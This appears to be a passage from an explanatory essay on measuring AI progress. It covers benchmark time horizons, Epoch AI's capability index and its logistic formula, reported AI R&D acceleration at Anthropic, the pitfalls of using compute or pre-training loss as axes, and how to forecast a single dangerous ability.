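Newsroom America also reports that models such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with a count of zero useful designs, unless the bar is lower than usefulness. The graded rating shows a good deal of progress that a count of useful designs would not detect.

Companies' data on their own work also point to a large gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from general capability scores. For the same models, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on September 1, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

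This is a serious reason not to read benchmark horizons as the length of job that an employee can hand over. The exact ratios deserve less weight, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as the impossible tasks that Naam's critics raised. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With $\beta$ at 1, that would cut its 80% horizon to a quarter of its length. If more than 20% were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was.

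### One scale for many benchmarks

Since individual benchmarks saturate, the research organisation Epoch AI combines them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that drew on nearly 40 benchmarks at launch. The underlying method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

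$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

$C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is its slope. All three are estimated only from the scores, without using release dates or compute. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale.

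This is the same curve used for time horizons, with capability replacing $\log h$ and difficulty replacing $\log t$. A steady gain in ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* says that 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

The slope determines whether scores on a benchmark seem to jump. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of machine learning on unusual data, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. As ECI increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. If 5 points still matched a doubling and doublings took 3.6 months, that would take about 9 months on ARC-AGI and 25 on WeirdML.

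Using a single scale means assuming that one number can sum up a model. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) despite being very capable in its field. It publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model can have a maths ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model, partly because some benchmarks are easy for people and hard for models.

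The formula also assumes that scores on every benchmark rise smoothly with capability. If scores fall before they rise, as on the U-shaped tasks that Wei, Kim and colleagues studied, the fit treats the dip as noise. Because the method assumes this smoothness, a benchmark's smooth fitted curve isn't evidence that the underlying ability grew smoothly.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

An index without a ceiling can show a change in the pace of progress that a nearly saturated benchmark would hide. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for such a change using AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about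 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. METR said much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) nevertheless called the report the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years.

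Mowshowitz describes another reading of the public data, in which Claude Mythos was a single step up and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. He argues that results from unreleased models rule this out. A single step and a faster rate can be hard to tell apart at first. If an index used to rise 10 points a year, a one-time step of 10 points followed by the old rate gives a gain of 20 after one year, and so does a doubled rate. After two years, the gain is 30 with the step and 40 with the doubled rate.

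The claim that progress doubled also assumes that a one-point gain means the same at every level. Epoch AI says this holds in theory, but it follows from the assumed shape of the curves. The same models would show a greater acceleration on a scale that stretched out the upper end. AECI scores are also not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because Anthropic uses mostly internal benchmarks with few links to the public ones (see the reference page *Epoch AI*).

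### Compute and loss as horizontal axes

Plotting abilities against training compute should separate the effect of scale from other changes over time, but companies seldom publish how much compute each model used. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-laws paper, released some figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) reports that most Claude models released that year used no more than $10^{26}$ FLOPs, that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes Anthropic's clarification that the FLOP figure includes reinforcement learning.

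Overestimating a model's training compute moves it to the right on the plot. If outsiders estimate that a model used $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs when it used $10^{26}$, its abilities seem to require four times as much compute as they did. If they overestimate compute only for the newest models, the curve looks flatter than it is.

Even with correct compute figures, a plot of scores against compute can mislead if algorithms improve quickly. Three models released a year apart, each trained with $10^{26}$ FLOPs, might score 20%, 60% and 90%. Plotted against compute, these scores would form a vertical line, the sharpest jump possible, although scale did not change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or 36-fold in two years. Seven of the eight tasks in Wei and colleagues' main evidence rose above chance within a 30-fold range of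 compute, so two years of better methods could shift a threshold by as much as the whole range. The compute-to-score boundaries that Zhang and Jin's team estimated for post-trained models move over time for the same reason.

Researchers sometimes correct for this with "effective compute", which multiplies the actual compute by the gain from better algorithms. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found estimates of the gain ranging from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. There may not be one right multiplier, because the gain can depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that an algorithm could cut the compute needed by a factor of 2 at $10^{15}$ FLOPs and by a factor of 1,000 at $10^{25}$, so a small test would badly underestimate its value at full scale.

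Pre-training loss avoids the need to count compute, and Du and colleagues had found that it lined up models of different sizes. Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's losses and proposed limits based partly on loss, which companies would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it doesn't register reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, gives figures for four OpenAI models:

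| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss threshold found in base models can't be used to predict when a model with different post-training will acquire an ability, because models with nearly equal losses can differ in ability. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 138 and a slope of 0.14, GPT-4o would score 18% and o3 would score 82%, with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the three but would score 47%, so a plot of score against loss would show a nearly vertical rise and then a decline. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly equal losses, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. A limit on loss could even push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks might be more dangerous.

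### Forecasting a single dangerous ability

An overall index measures how fast models are improving in general, but safety researchers often want to know when models will acquire one particular ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. Even a sudden change in that ability could barely affect the index. Suppose an index simply averaged the capability implied by each of 40 benchmarks, all with a slope of 0.14, and scores on one of them suddenly rose from 5% to 95%. That benchmark's implied capability would rise by 42 points, but the index would rise by only about 1. At 5 points per doubling, with a doubling every 3.6 months, that is about three weeks of ordinary progress.

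The index could still help to forecast the ability if someone knew where the ability lay on the scale, but estimating a benchmark's difficulty requires models that sometimes succeed on it. With a slope of 0.14, a model with a true success rate of 1% is 33 index points below a 50% success rate, and a model with a rate of 0.1% is 49 points below. At the same pace, closing those gaps would take about two years and three years. A test of 100 questions would often give a score of zero in both cases, and the slope would be unknown too.

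On EBR-bench, three recent models were the first to improve substantially with practice. People might have expected an advance like this from a rising general index, but they could not have used the index to predict which models would make it. The result also does not establish that the change was abrupt, since earlier models may have made gains too small for the test to detect.

Testing a dangerous ability at several levels of difficulty would give better warning of it. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty detect small differences between models, but only within a narrow range of capability, while questions of widely varying difficulty cover a wider range but give noisier results unless there are many more of them. Models might score zero on a test that requires completing an entire cyberattack until shortly before they succeed, whereas easier attacks,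 or the same attack with hints, could show progress years earlier. The forecast would then depend on progress on the easier versions carrying over to the full task, and models that have mastered each step separately can't always combine them.
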